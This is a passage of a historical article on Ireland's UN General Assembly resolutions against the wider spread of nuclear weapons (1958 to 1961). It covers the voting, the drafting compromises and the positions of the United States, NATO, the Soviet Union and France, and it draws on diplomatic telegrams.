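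France had different objections. Its delegate, Jules Moch, did not want the nuclear powers to entrench their monopoly while remaining free to continue the arms race. Three months before France's first nuclear test, he also complained of discriminatory attempts to halt "the scientific development of a particular country". He said that weapons transfers were almost impossible to check and that the powers should deal with real disarmament first. He abstained instead of voting no because he thought measures like Ireland's would have to follow disarmament.

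Several supporters said they were voting only for a procedure. The Turkish delegate welcomed the absence of substantive recommendations, which would have raised problems the committee had not dealt with. Henry Cabot Lodge, for the United States, said that sending the question to the Ten-Nation Committee did not imply that anyone could settle it separately from the rest of disarmament. The United States therefore voted for Aiken's resolution without yet accepting his central argument.

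The committee approved the draft by 66 votes to none, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 20 November by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. The totals changed because Spain now voted in favour and a few countries were present for only one of the two votes. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959) shows that the United States, Britain and every other NATO member of the UN except France voted yes. The Soviet Union and its allies abstained with all nine of their seats, which included separate ones for Ukraine and Byelorussia. So did France, Peru and the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan.

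### Resolution 1576 and the exchange of blocs

Nothing came of the study, because the Soviet-bloc delegations walked out of the Ten-Nation Committee in June 1960, before its members had seriously discussed the Assembly's suggestion. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1120th Meeting* (1960), Aiken presented a text that went further and called on governments to act immediately. It also had co-sponsors, which an Irish note listed as Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco. The American ambassador in Dublin, Stockdale (1961), passed the note on to Washington in *Irish Item on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons*.

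The new text still called for a permanent agreement with inspection. Until governments reached one, it called on nuclear states not to hand over control of their weapons or share the information needed to make them, and on other states not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Both commitments would be temporary and voluntary. Aiken told the committee that he was not asking the nuclear powers to surrender any weapons.

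The Netherlands had supported the 1959 resolution but would not vote for this one. Its delegate regretted that Ireland had dropped the study and put the international agreement second to a moral obligation that each state was to accept on its own. The delegate objected that this obligation had no time limit and no adequate inspection, so a state that cheated would gain a military advantage over those that complied. Víctor Belaúnde of Peru also objected that Ireland was imposing an obligation whose only guarantee of compliance was a presumption of good faith. He thought such a presumption out of place in a world of "morbid mistrust between States".

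Bulgaria said it would vote for the Irish draft, although it preferred a Polish one that also dealt with foreign bases. The full Assembly voted on 20 December 1960. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960) shows how far the two blocs had switched positions.

| | Resolution 1380 (1959) | Resolution 1576 (1960) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain | For | Abstained |
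| France | Abstained | Abstained |
| Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey | For | Abstained |
| Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Norway | For | For |
| Soviet bloc (nine seats) | Abstained | For |
| Total | 68–0–12 | 68–0–26 |

Resolutions 1380 and 1576 each received 68 yes votes, but the equal totals are a coincidence. Only 46 states voted for both. Twenty-two that had voted for 1380 abstained on 1576, including nine NATO members and nine Latin American states. The 22 new yes votes came from the nine Soviet-bloc states, twelve countries that had just joined the UN (mostly in Africa), and Morocco.

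The change in wording explains the Western abstentions fairly well. A study committed nobody to anything, whereas an immediate promise would have restrained NATO governments that could not check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its own. But the wording does not explain why the Soviet bloc shifted toward support, because the new text still allowed American weapons in allied countries, which had been the bloc's main objection in 1959.

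### Drafting Resolution 1665

By the summer of 1961 Aiken had won over each superpower once, but never both at the same time. This time Ireland circulated its draft before submitting it. On 18 August it gave the Americans a preliminary version and invited comments. Ronan, who handled the negotiations in New York, reported to Dublin that British, French, Canadian, Japanese, Polish and Soviet officials also received copies. He then discussed the text with other delegations, notably the Dutch and the Italians.

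#### An agreement in place of immediate restraint

Ireland now called on all states, especially the nuclear ones, to use their "best endeavours" to conclude an international agreement containing the two pledges. Ronan described this as much stronger than the 1960 resolution, which had called for temporary, voluntary restraint. It was stronger because it aimed at a treaty, but no government had to refrain from anything until that treaty existed, and in that respect it was weaker.

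The August draft would have kept the earlier request in place, because its first operative paragraph reaffirmed Resolution 1576. By mid-November Aiken was willing to delete that paragraph, and in the final text the Assembly only recalls 1576 in the preamble. The deletion removed the unverified promise that the Netherlands and Peru had objected to, and both countries spoke in favour of the new draft. Belaúnde welcomed the change from a voluntary declaration to an international agreement.

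#### Control or possession

The resolution adopted by the UN General Assembly (1961) describes an agreement under which nuclear states would "refrain from relinquishing control" of their weapons and other states would not manufacture them or "otherwise acquire control" of them. On 13 November Ronan told an American diplomat that Ireland had changed "control" to "possession" in the non-nuclear states' promise. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Irish Resolution* (1961), a telegram to Washington about the conversation, records the American reply that "possession" would cause difficulties. Ireland went back to "control".

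An allied air force with American bombs loaded on its aircraft might be said to possess them, even if an American officer kept the power to release them. Aiken had described a stricter rule in 1960, telling the committee that nuclear powers could retain their weapons if these stayed "in the possession and under the control of their own forces". By dropping the reference to possession, Ireland avoided restricting this kind of nuclear sharing but gave up part of what Aiken had said he wanted.

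India's delegate also said in the debate that he would have preferred "transfer of control" to "relinquishing control". He may have been thinking of a nuclear state that let an ally share control of a weapon but kept a veto over its use. Such a state would have transferred some control without clearly relinquishing it. Ireland kept its wording, which left room for argument about jointly owned forces.

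The United States also had to decide whether to state publicly how it understood the word. In October it told its NATO allies that it would vote for the Irish text if Ireland accepted certain amendments, and asked what they thought of adding an interpretive statement in the Assembly, according to the US Department of State's *NAC meeting October 11* (1961). In the department's *Irish resolution nuclear weapons* (1961), American diplomats in New York warned that such a statement could bring the whole question of NATO sharing into the Assembly's debate. It could also expose the United States to the charge of a "disingenuous attempt to mislead world" over its own disarmament plan.

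#### Inspection

The operative part of Ireland's early drafts of 1961 had states promise to facilitate inspection, but nobody could settle who would be inspected. Ronan told the Americans that the nuclear powers could not agree on what inspections they would accept, so including them would prevent any action. In mid-November he was redrafting the clause to cover only non-nuclear states.

Ronan's report explains that Ireland eventually moved inspection to the preamble out of deference to the Soviet Union. The Assembly says there that it believes an agreement "subject to inspection and control" is necessary, in a sentence Ireland copied almost word for word from Resolution 1576. Western governments could point to the phrase, but it didn't require the Soviet Union to do anything. The sentence doesn't specify whose promises inspectors would check, so Ireland also avoided choosing between inspecting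 every state and inspecting only those without nuclear weapons.

#### Information about making weapons

The version Ireland circulated on 17 November dealt only with the weapons themselves. In the final text of 29 November, nuclear states would also refrain from "transmitting the information necessary for their manufacture". Ronan explains only that the idea had been in the 1960 resolution and it seemed best to keep it.

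The clause closed a gap, because a nuclear state could otherwise have taught an ally to build a bomb without giving up control of its own weapons. But it covers only information, not reactors or nuclear material. This limit was already relevant in the 1961 debate, when the Iraqi delegate accused France of helping Israel build a reactor that could be used to make weapons. Israel replied that its research was peaceful.

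#### Who would negotiate

Ireland considered referring the agreement to a particular body but decided against it, partly because Resolution 1380 of 1959 had depended on a committee that collapsed. In late 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating over who would sit on that committee's successor. The UN Disarmament Commission was available, but it included every UN member, and Ronan reported that the major powers considered it peripheral to disarmament.

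Aiken only suggested, in his speech, that experts from the nuclear powers draft the agreement and that other states join later. A year earlier, Indonesia had proposed the opposite, a drafting committee of only non-nuclear states. Aiken's version gave the small states less influence over the treaty but was more acceptable to the governments whose signatures mattered most.

### Adoption by acclamation

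The First Committee took up the draft on 30 November and debated it briefly, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 1209th meeting* (1961). The Ukrainian foreign minister, speaking for the Soviet bloc, praised Ireland's initiative and supported the draft, but complained that it did not cover the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries' territory. He saw no difference between moving weapons there and giving up control of them, and he then criticized West Germany. The American delegate replied that NATO's stockpiles were only meant to deter an attack. Both sides were about to approve the same text, though they openly disagreed about American warheads in Europe.

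El Salvador then proposed adding "or acquiring them" to the preamble to match the operative paragraph. In the preamble, non-nuclear states would refrain from "manufacturing" the weapons, while in the operative paragraph they would also refrain from acquiring control of them. Aiken said that he would have liked to accept, but that several delegations had already seen the text and he thought it better to leave it alone, so the mismatch is still in the resolution. The addition would not have changed the substance, but reopening an agreed text might have invited amendments about foreign bases or inspection.

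The remaining difficulty was France, whose delegation had told Ireland that it admired the initiative but could not support the draft and would have to abstain if there was a vote. Ronan's side suggested acclamation to make the French position easier, and the French agreed "with some reluctance". Belaúnde, a former president of the Assembly, agreed to propose that the committee approve the draft unanimously without a vote. Nobody objected, and the chairman declared the draft adopted. The full Assembly adopted it the same way on 4 December.

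A recorded vote would probably have produced no votes against and at least one abstention, which would still have been a better result than in either previous year. Because the resolution passed by acclamation, Ireland could say that the whole Assembly, including all four nuclear powers, had adopted it.

### Resolution 1664, adopted the same day

Sweden and seven other states, including Austria, Ethiopia and Tunisia, had proposed a separate draft on the same problem, which became Resolution 1664. It asked the UN secretary-general to find out under what conditions states without nuclear weapons might promise not to make or acquire them, and "to refuse to receive" another country's nuclear weapons on their territory. The sponsors invited Ireland to join them. Ronan answered that Ireland would vote for the draft but could not sponsor it, because Ireland did not feel able to ask non-nuclear states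 to refuse the help of nuclear-armed allies.

Many delegations disliked the Swedish draft because they thought it threatened existing defence arrangements. The United States argued that the conditions that made those arrangements necessary would have to disappear first. The committee approved the draft by 57 votes to 12, with 32 abstentions, and the full Assembly approved it on 4 December by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Question of disarmament* (1961) lists the Assembly vote as non-recorded, so the names of the opponents come from Ronan's account of the committee. The United States, Britain, France, Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Nicaragua voted no there.

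All twelve had abstained on Resolution 1576 a year earlier. Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway, the NATO members that had voted for 1576, also voted for the Swedish draft. NATO therefore split the same way in 1961 as in 1960, but none of its members objected to Resolution 1665.

The comparison is good evidence that Ireland's omission of stationed weapons mattered. Sweden asked for much less than Ireland in one way, since Ireland wanted a treaty and Sweden wanted only an inquiry, which the UN completed the following spring. Ten NATO members still voted against the inquiry. The hosting clause is the obvious reason, and the one the United States gave. With a similar clause, Ireland would almost certainly have lost the support of the United States and Britain, and any chance of acclamation.

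The two drafts also differed in how they were prepared. Ireland had spent more than three months showing its text to the main governments and adjusting it, and had worked on the subject for three years before that. We therefore can't tell from the votes how much effect the wording had and how much the preparation had.

The control formula alone was not enough to prevent abstentions either. Resolution 1576 used the phrase "relinquishing control" in 1960, and the United States and nine of its allies abstained. Resolution 1380 had used nearly the same words in 1959, and the Soviet bloc abstained. In 1961 Ireland removed the demand for immediate restraint, which addressed the Western complaint of 1960. The Soviet complaint of 1959 still applied fully to the 1961 text, and the Ukrainian minister repeated it while supporting the resolution.

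## How the United States, its allies and the Soviet Union came to accept the proposal

The Assembly votes show when governments changed sides, but only partly why. The declassified telegrams between the State Department and its missions in New York, Paris and Dublin are a better record of the American reasons. American officials agreed with Aiken's aim from the start, but they did not want a rule that might limit what they could offer NATO.

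### What the United States had promised NATO

Sputnik showed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities, which weakened the allies' faith in the American guarantee to defend them. An ally that doubted the guarantee could build its own bomb, as France was doing, so the United States tried to offer the others a better alternative.

The United States first offered its allies the NATO stockpile, the basis of nuclear sharing. In December 1957 the heads of NATO governments decided to keep nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The allies would own the aircraft or missiles, but Americans would keep custody of the warheads, as US law required, until the president released them.

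The second offer was the Multilateral Force. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter told the allies that the United States could commit five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles to NATO if they agreed on how to run the force jointly. By 1963 the plan had become a fleet of 25 surface ships with crews from several countries. The fleet would give West Germany and other allies a share in nuclear weapons without giving any of them a national arsenal. Nobody had settled who would decide to fire the missiles. If the United States kept a veto, no ally would gain control of them, but if NATO decided by majority vote, states with no nuclear weapons of their own could help decide to launch them.

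Ireland first proposed a ban on supplying weapons, which could have ruled out both plans. Its later wording, a ban on giving up control of them, still left it unclear whether the joint force would be allowed. Even a rule that allowed both plans might have worried the allies, who wanted assurance that the United States could do more for them if the Soviet threat grew.

### 1958: a shared aim and an unwelcome text

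In early October 1958 the State Department told its mission at the UN that the Irish idea was "potentially dangerous". It instructed the mission to talk Aiken out of it and to urge the British and French to do the same. The department wanted to keep the right to make nuclear weapons available to other countries until there was a comprehensive disarmament agreement. It also argued that the Soviet Union could evade a ban while the West would have to obey it, and that the West could not accept limits on its nuclear defence while the Soviet bloc's conventional forces had none.

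Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, replied on 23 October in *Irish Proposals* that Ireland had little support and that NATO members and other allies could probably defeat its proposal. But many delegations, including some allies, would abstain because they did not want to vote against stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Lodge had also found no argument for a no vote that would "sound reasonable and persuasive" in public. He suggested adding some words about the spread of nuclear weapons to the Western draft on nuclear tests, since delegations could more easily vote against an embarrassing text if they had an alternative.

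Dulles, the secretary of state, sent him arguments the next day in a State Department telegram dated 24 October 1958. He wrote that the United States shared the Irish aim but could not accept obligations that nobody could verify. He argued that a worldwide halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons would achieve the same result and could be checked. He thought states in serious danger would ignore a ban on transfers alone.

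Dulles then added a reason that Lodge could not use in public. The United States was still arranging the NATO stockpile, and critics could say that this spread nuclear weapons, although Dulles maintained that it would not because Americans would keep custody. This explanation does not quite fit the department's earlier instruction, which had claimed a right to make weapons available to others. Washington was trying to protect its freedom to go further as well as to avoid an embarrassing debate about the stockpile.

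Boland (1958), in *Letter from Frederick H. Boland to Con Cremin (Dublin)*, told the head of his department on 20 November that the Western powers were "resolutely opposed" to anything that would stop the United States from giving nuclear weapons to its partners. Boland thought Aiken had mistaken polite remarks for promises of support and had given up on a full vote only at the last minute. He believed nearly the whole Western camp would have voted no. By withdrawing, Aiken spared them the embarrassment of doing so and gained some goodwill. His support for the Western draft on nuclear tests also helped, and relations with the American delegation were much better than in 1957.

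Aiken then postponed his return to Ireland to keep lobbying. In *Disarmament*, an undated telegram from the U.S. Mission to the United Nations, apparently from early November 1958, Lodge described a visit from Aiken. Aiken argued that the test-ban talks would probably fail over inspection, but that the powers could still agree on a rule against transfers. He wanted to go to Washington and meet the officials who opposed him. Lodge supported the trip, partly because he hoped the officials would influence Aiken. He warned his superiors not to underestimate the proposal, which he called a "real bell ringer in international politics".

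### 1959: early drafts and a cautious yes

In 1959 Ireland began lobbying months before the Assembly met. O'Driscoll's essay for the Wilson Center describes how Boland gauged opinion at the UN that June and built relationships with its Secretariat and with James Barco, Lodge's deputy. Officials in Dublin also gave the American embassy successive drafts.

The first answer came in July, when Dillon, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told the embassy that the American position was basically unchanged. He said that the lack of verification was perhaps the most important objection. He also complained that the proposal treated the two superpowers alike, although American public opinion would press its government to respect an Assembly resolution and the Soviet Union faced no such pressure. He added that a debate would give Soviet delegates a platform for denouncing American weapons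 abroad.

Ambassador Scott McLeod reported Aiken's reply on 5 August, in the U.S. Embassy in Dublin's *Irish Draft Resolution on Nuclear Club* (1959). Aiken was annoyed by the remark about putting the superpowers on the same plane, since he had publicly denounced Soviet actions in Hungary. He said that the Soviet Union already had plenty of propaganda opportunities, and that Washington should accept a reasonable inspection system because no perfect one existed. McLeod reminded him that the US Senate would have to approve any treaty. Neither side changed the other's position much, and American officials came to regard further attempts to persuade Aiken as "futile", according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, a newspaper summary of the telegrams.

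That summer Aiken also had to decide how hard to attack nuclear sharing itself. The United States had just agreed to give West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Canada classified information for training their forces to use nuclear weapons. MacWhite (1959), in *Notice from First Secretary Eoin MacWhite To All Irish Diplomatic Missions*, told Irish diplomats on 14 July that Aiken was "very much afraid" these agreements would damage the campaign. The Irish government recognised that the agreements did not transfer the weapons themselves, but it worried that they looked like a step towards doing so and might provoke countermoves, especially since West Germany was one of the partners.

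Aiken had raised this with the American ambassador on 9 July, but he did not want a formal protest. MacWhite told the missions to use the Irish arguments only if the subject came up, and he did not send the notice to the embassy in Washington. According to O'Driscoll, MacWhite had advised Aiken that a strong denunciation would be counterproductive. It would have pleased Moscow but confirmed the American suspicion that the Irish proposal was a way of attacking NATO's defences.

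By October the United States had decided to vote yes. The State Department's *Irish Disarmament Resolution* (1959), a telegram to the UN mission, described the vote as agreement to refer the question to a competent committee "rather than a judgment on substance". The department reserved the right to reconsider if Ireland changed the text, and hoped that accepting the resolution would prevent a more objectionable compromise. Lodge (1959), in *Irish Disarmament Resolution*, reported on 23 October that he had told the French, the British and then Aiken of the decision, and that Aiken was "greatly pleased".

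The softer request probably contributed more to this than the word "control" did. Aiken's August draft already referred to "handing over the control" of nuclear weapons, but it asked negotiators to consider the question "with a view to achieving" an agreement. The adopted text only suggested that they study whether an agreement was feasible.

Britain was just as careful not to read much into its vote. In the UK Parliament's *HC Deb 18 November 1959 vol 613 cc1138-9* (1959), Denis Healey, an opposition MP, asked whether a yes vote meant Britain would never support giving control of warheads to countries that had not made their own. Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, answered that "an affirmative vote for this resolution implies support for the resolution".

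### 1960: pressure on the allies to abstain

In 1960 the proposal's call for immediate restraint turned the United States against it again. In a telegram in early November, Dillon told the American mission to NATO he was "disturbed" that Britain and some other allies had failed to see how restrictive the Irish text was. He instructed the mission to raise the matter on 9 November in the North Atlantic Council, where the allies' representatives meet, and to urge them to join the United States in abstaining (State Department 1960).

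Dillon admitted that a promise not to relinquish control did not strictly rule out future nuclear sharing, the point Britain was relying on to justify voting yes. But he called the distinction "artificial" and thought it would not justify a later claim that the resolution allowed a larger stockpile or a stronger arrangement. He did not want the United States to take on an implied moral commitment with no time limit. Verification, which he had put first in July 1959, was now "not major point". The change suggests that NATO's future had been the main obstacle all along, although verification was easier to discuss with the Irish.

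Dillon also argued that if the Soviet Union feared more nuclear states, a resolution of this kind would reduce the pressure on it to accept serious disarmament, such as a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons. Aiken's case depended on the opposite judgement, that the spread of nuclear weapons was too dangerous to leave unchecked as leverage for a larger deal.

Britain gave in to the pressure. In mid-November the State Department told its mission in New York that the British had decided to abstain, mainly because a divided NATO vote might look like a split over policy. Australia also planned to abstain and had urged Britain to do the same. Britain does not seem to have changed its mind about what the text meant. Canada, also a NATO member, voted for the same text.

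On 14 December, six days before the Assembly voted, the Irish ambassador in Washington tried once more. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), he told Charles Bohlen, a senior official, that the Canadian decision had encouraged Aiken and asked what was stopping the United States. Bohlen objected to declarations that nobody could enforce. He also said the resolution might be interpreted as barring the NATO stockpile, though he conceded that the stockpile did not spread weapons to non-nuclear states. The timing was bad for Ireland, which was asking for a promise about transfers in the same week that Herter offered the allies a joint missile force.

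### What the Soviet Union wanted

The evidence for Soviet motives is less direct. It consists mainly of public speeches, remarks to Irish diplomats and Western guesses, but all of it suggests concern about West German nuclear weapons. In the 1959 UN debate, the Czechoslovak delegate claimed that West Germany was trying to produce nuclear weapons and expected to equip its army with them by 1961. A year later, in the General Assembly's First Committee, the Bulgarian delegate said that the United States was trying to satisfy West German demands for nuclear arms "under cover" of NATO. Aiken told Lodge in 1958 that the Russians were "terrified" of a West German bomb.

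An agreement like the one Ireland proposed would have prevented West Germany from building a nuclear bomb or gaining control of an American one, but it would have left American warheads on West German soil. For the Soviet Union, this was a partial gain that required giving up very little, since it did not want its European allies to control nuclear weapons either.

Aiken thought China gave the Soviet Union another reason to agree. He believed the Russians did not want to arm China, because they would lose control over it, and that they would welcome an international rule as an excuse to refuse. The Irish ambassador suggested this to Bohlen in 1960, and Bohlen agreed that it might be right. Aiken was too confident in 1958, because the Soviet Union had secretly agreed the year before to give China a sample bomb. In June 1959 it told China that it would not deliver the bomb, citing the test-ban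 talks in Geneva. The Soviet government therefore used arms control as an excuse with China, as Aiken expected, but this does not prove that it supported his resolutions for that purpose.

None of these motives explains why the Soviet bloc supported Ireland's single paragraph in 1958, abstained in 1959 and voted yes in 1960, since the gap over American warheads was there each time. Zorin hinted at a reason in November 1958, when he told Aiken that the idea was "good" but that he was glad Aiken had not forced a vote on the whole draft, because that would have led delegations to take positions against the principle. Tactics may explain much of the rest. In 1959 the Soviet Union was promoting its own plan for general and complete disarmament, and a separate Irish measure distracted from it. In 1960, with the United States reluctant, a yes vote made the Soviet bloc look more willing than NATO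 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union also got a concession in 1961, when Ireland moved inspection out of the operative part of the text. The Soviet Union could support the resolution without accepting the American view of what "control" meant. It could endorse a treaty now and argue about the Multilateral Force, the proposed joint fleet, during the negotiations. The NATO records in *North Atlantic Council meetings on Non-Profileration 1964/1965* show the Soviet delegation in Geneva still attacking the force in July 1964, while the American delegation insisted that it was compatible with non-dissemination.

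### 1961: a new administration and a reluctant alliance

O'Driscoll writes that Aiken waited impatiently for Kennedy to replace Eisenhower. Aiken kept pressing his proposal in the meantime, and put forward his most demanding text only weeks before Kennedy took office. He saw the change of president as an opening. In March 1961 his department sent its missions a memorandum on arms control that commented on an article by Kennedy and repeated Aiken's preference for small steps.

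On 16 August Aiken discussed the next resolution with the new American ambassador, Grant Stockdale, and mentioned that Ireland had sounded out the Soviet Union. Two days later an embassy official asked Ronan about these soundings. According to Stockdale's despatch to Washington, Ronan knew of no recent ones and thought Aiken might have been "carried away" by his concern and have had older conversations with Russian delegates in mind. Aiken therefore had less evidence than he implied when he assured the Americans of Soviet interest.

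#### Why Washington changed its mind

In September 1961 Kennedy presented an American disarmament plan to the Assembly. Its first stage included promises by nuclear states not to relinquish control of their weapons and by other states not to make them, in language very close to Ireland's 1960 resolution. The Soviet Union submitted its own declaration. Ronan (1961), in *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin (Dublin)*, thought the two declarations had improved Ireland's chances, because both mentioned that steps against the spread of nuclear weapons could come before an agreement on complete disarmament. So the United States could no longer easily use against Ireland the argument it had made since 1958, that the problem had to be solved as part of disarmament.

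The resolution was still a small matter in Washington. In an October paper on the test ban, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Rusk (1961) mentioned it in a parenthesis about "other minor resolutions". Aiken's reasoning had not convinced everyone either. In the U.S. Embassy in Dublin's *Article by Mr Aiken on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1961), First Secretary Edward Prince criticised a piece Aiken had published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Prince asked why an agreement was necessary if it was so clearly in every state's interest not to spread nuclear weapons. If it was not, he argued, inspection was essential.

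Prince's challenge is fair, but he made the choice too stark. A state may prefer to go without nuclear weapons only as long as its neighbours do the same, and an agreement can give each of them some assurance about the others. Aiken made this argument in his article. Prince rightly thought it "wholly unrealistic" for Communist China.

#### The argument in the NATO Council

On 11 October Elbridge Durbrow, of the American mission to NATO, reported to the State Department how the North Atlantic Council had reacted to the American plan to vote for an amended Irish text. The Americans argued that the promise in the text covered national forces but not a multinational one. André de Staercke of Belgium replied that the resolution would also bind allies without nuclear weapons, which would be promising not to accept any. The Dutch representative and Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, shared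 his concern, and Durbrow recommended delay.

The Council returned to the question on 25 October. Thomas Finletter, the American representative, described the meeting in a telegram to the State Department. He had offered the allies an internal resolution recording that NATO considered the Irish text compatible with the stockpile and with any future multilateral force. Most of them did not think this was enough.

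| Members | Position on 25 October 1961 |
|---|---|
| United States | The text was acceptable without further changes |
| Britain | Would vote for it as it stood, but preferred to add "control of" |
| Canada, Denmark, Norway | Broadly willing to support it |
| Turkey | Between the American and Belgian positions, but closer to Belgium's |
| Belgium, Netherlands, Greece, Italy, Iceland | Would support it only with the British change |
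| France, Portugal | Would abstain whatever the wording |

The critics' main worry was that voters at home and governments outside NATO would see a yes vote as a moral promise not to take nuclear weapons. They thought a private understanding in the Council would not change that, and their ministers would have to defend NATO's nuclear plans in parliament after apparently voting against them. The Dutch representative reminded the Americans that they had themselves warned against implied moral commitments a year earlier. Stikker called accepting an ambiguous text "worst of all policies".

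Finletter was "sincerely disturbed" and recommended that Rusk personally review the matter before the United States approved the text. Britain suggested that the non-nuclear states pledge not to accept *control of* nuclear weapons, so that allies could go on hosting American warheads and training with them. It promised to ask Ireland for the change. This explains the American objection to "possession" in November, which Stevenson (1961) reported from New York. Most of the alliance's support depended on the word "control".

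Canada wanted the promises of the nuclear and non-nuclear states to be part of a single international agreement. Adlai Stevenson, Kennedy's ambassador to the UN, sent the State Department a Canadian redraft to that effect in a telegram on 20 October. The Irish text then under discussion put the non-nuclear states' promise in a separate paragraph, and the Canadians feared that it would seem to apply before any agreement existed. Ireland's August draft had joined the two promises as Canada wanted, and the adopted resolution joined them again. The resolution also referred to acquiring control of nuclear weapons. The Netherlands and Italy, which had held out on 25 October, both spoke in favor of the resolution five weeks later.

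### Why France held out

Before its first nuclear test, France had reason to oppose the proposal, because a rule that took effect in time would have stopped its programme. Aiken tried to remove this worry by telling McLeod in August 1959 that he had always intended France to be the fourth and last member of the nuclear club, and by suggesting that the question go to the foreign ministers of four powers, including France. He could not promise that other governments would agree.

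France tested a bomb in February 1960, and Ireland's draft of August 1961 counted it among "the four Powers at present possessing" nuclear weapons. France still refused to support the draft, so the fear of being shut out cannot fully explain its refusal. At the NATO meeting in October 1961, the French representative said that the resolution could serve no useful purpose but that France would accept limits on dissemination as part of a disarmament agreement. Jules Moch had argued much the same in 1959.

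France objected on principle that the existing nuclear powers would give up nothing under the Irish proposal. This position also suited President Charles de Gaulle, who wanted a national nuclear force because he did not trust the American guarantee. Aiken argued that every new nuclear state made the world more dangerous, and France, as the newest, could hardly endorse that argument without casting doubt on its own decision. Irish diplomats never overcame the French objection and could only arrange for the resolution to be adopted without a vote.

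### How much of this was Irish persuasion?

The change in how American diplomats interpreted "control" is the clearest sign that Kennedy's arrival mattered. In November 1960 Dillon had called the distinction between sharing weapons and giving up control of them artificial, but in October 1961 American diplomats relied on it to win over the same allies. Ireland had also made the text easier to accept by calling for an agreement instead of immediate restraint. But the Dutch and Belgians still thought the text implied a moral commitment, and the United States was willing to accept one. O'Driscoll is therefore probably right that the political will in Washington came with the new administration.

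The French tests are a weaker explanation. They showed that the spread of nuclear weapons was a real problem, and Polish and other delegates used them as a warning about West Germany. But the first test took place after the United States voted yes in 1959 and before it abstained in 1960, so it did not by itself make the United States more willing. The disarmament declarations of 1961 probably mattered more, because they put both superpowers on record in favour of steps that Ireland was asking for and made it awkward for either to oppose them. Ireland may also have influenced the American declaration, whose wording closely follows the 1960 resolution, but the similarity alone does not prove it.

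Irish diplomacy had most effect on the allies and on the details of the text. Ireland circulated drafts early, found out which words each government could not accept, and was willing to change them. The allies' own suggestions were just as important, since Britain supplied the phrase that satisfied most of NATO. Aiken's arguments in private meetings seem to have changed few American minds, and the officials who met him usually kept their objections.

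His public campaign influenced governments differently, by forcing them to take a position every year on an aim they could not comfortably oppose. Lodge had noticed this in 1958, when he believed that NATO and its friends had the votes to defeat Ireland but could not find a respectable reason to use them. When the United States turned against the proposal again in 1960, Dillon asked the allies only to abstain.

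## Why Ireland was the state that led

Several UN members were more likely candidates than Ireland to put the two pledges to the General Assembly. Ireland had joined only in December 1955, Sweden and Canada knew far more about nuclear technology, and India and Poland had already made nuclear proposals. Ireland's main advantage was that neither superpower could easily dismiss it as an agent of the other. It owed this partly to accidents of Irish history and partly to choices that Aiken and his officials made.

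### Western, but outside NATO

The Soviet Union kept Ireland out of the UN for nine years. It vetoed the Irish application in August 1946, citing Ireland's neutrality in the Second World War and the two countries' lack of diplomatic relations, according to the Royal Irish Academy and National Archives of Ireland's *Ireland 60 Years at the United Nations*. John A. Costello, prime minister when Ireland took up its seat, said at Yale in March 1956 that Irish policy at the UN would be strongly anti-communist and pro-Western. Liam Cosgrave, Aiken's predecessor as foreign minister, told parliament that July that Ireland would keep "a position of independence" but would support the defenders of the free world wherever possible.

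Ireland had stayed out of NATO because of its quarrel with Britain over Northern Ireland. In *Memorandum by Frank Aiken of a meeting with Francis P. Matthews*, Aiken (1951) recorded telling the American ambassador that the previous Irish government had feared Article 4 of the NATO treaty might imply that Ireland accepted Northern Ireland as British territory. Ireland shared NATO's view of the Soviet Union but had no alliance obligations. This mattered in 1960, when the United States used the North Atlantic Council, where Ireland had no seat, to press its allies to abstain.

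Aiken openly criticized communist governments while asking for their votes. In the autumn of 1959 Ireland co-sponsored a resolution on China's treatment of Tibet, which passed by 45 votes to 9, with 26 abstentions, as Aiken later reminded parliament (Oireachtas 1960). The Soviet bloc cast the nine votes against, but only abstained on Resolution 1380 a month later. O'Driscoll writes in his Wilson Center essay that Eastern-bloc diplomats admired Aiken despite Ireland's anti-communism because they thought he sincerely wanted to reduce tension. He cites an Irish report from December 1957 that described Poland's reaction as encouraging.

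Historians disagree about how neutral Ireland was. O'Driscoll (2023), in the chapter *Ireland* in a book on neutral Europe and nonproliferation, argues that neutrality and bridge-building between the blocs allowed Ireland to advance its resolutions. The French researcher Hautecouverture (2007), in *Non prolifération et désarmement*, cites studies of Assembly votes that find strong Irish support for the Western group from 1955 onwards. He quotes the historian Christophe Gillissen, who concluded that Ireland was not one of the neutral and non-aligned states but "a small progressive Western state". Irish diplomats sometimes made a similar distinction. According to Dodis, a database of Swiss diplomatic documents, the Irish ambassador in Berne remarked in January 1969 that Ireland, unlike Switzerland, was not permanently neutral.

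Gillissen's description fits the nuclear campaign better. Ireland chose wording that did not affect American warheads in Europe, and it declined to co-sponsor the Swedish draft of 1961. A government trying to keep an equal distance from both blocs would have found these choices hard to defend. O'Driscoll himself notes that the governments most resistant to Aiken were Ireland's ideological friends, chiefly the United States and its NATO allies. Being recognisably Western probably helped Ireland more with those governments than being neutral did.

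### An anti-colonial past and no nuclear programme

Most of Ireland had been independent of Britain only since 1922, and Aiken had fought in the war that won independence. He told the Assembly in October 1960 that he had joined a revolutionary army in 1913, that it had captured most of its weapons from its enemy, and that there had been no United Nations to appeal to. Michael Lillis, a former Irish diplomat, quotes the speech in *Aiken's Playpen* (Dublin Review of Books, 2010), his review of a memoir by Noel Dorr, a junior member of the Irish delegation in 1961.

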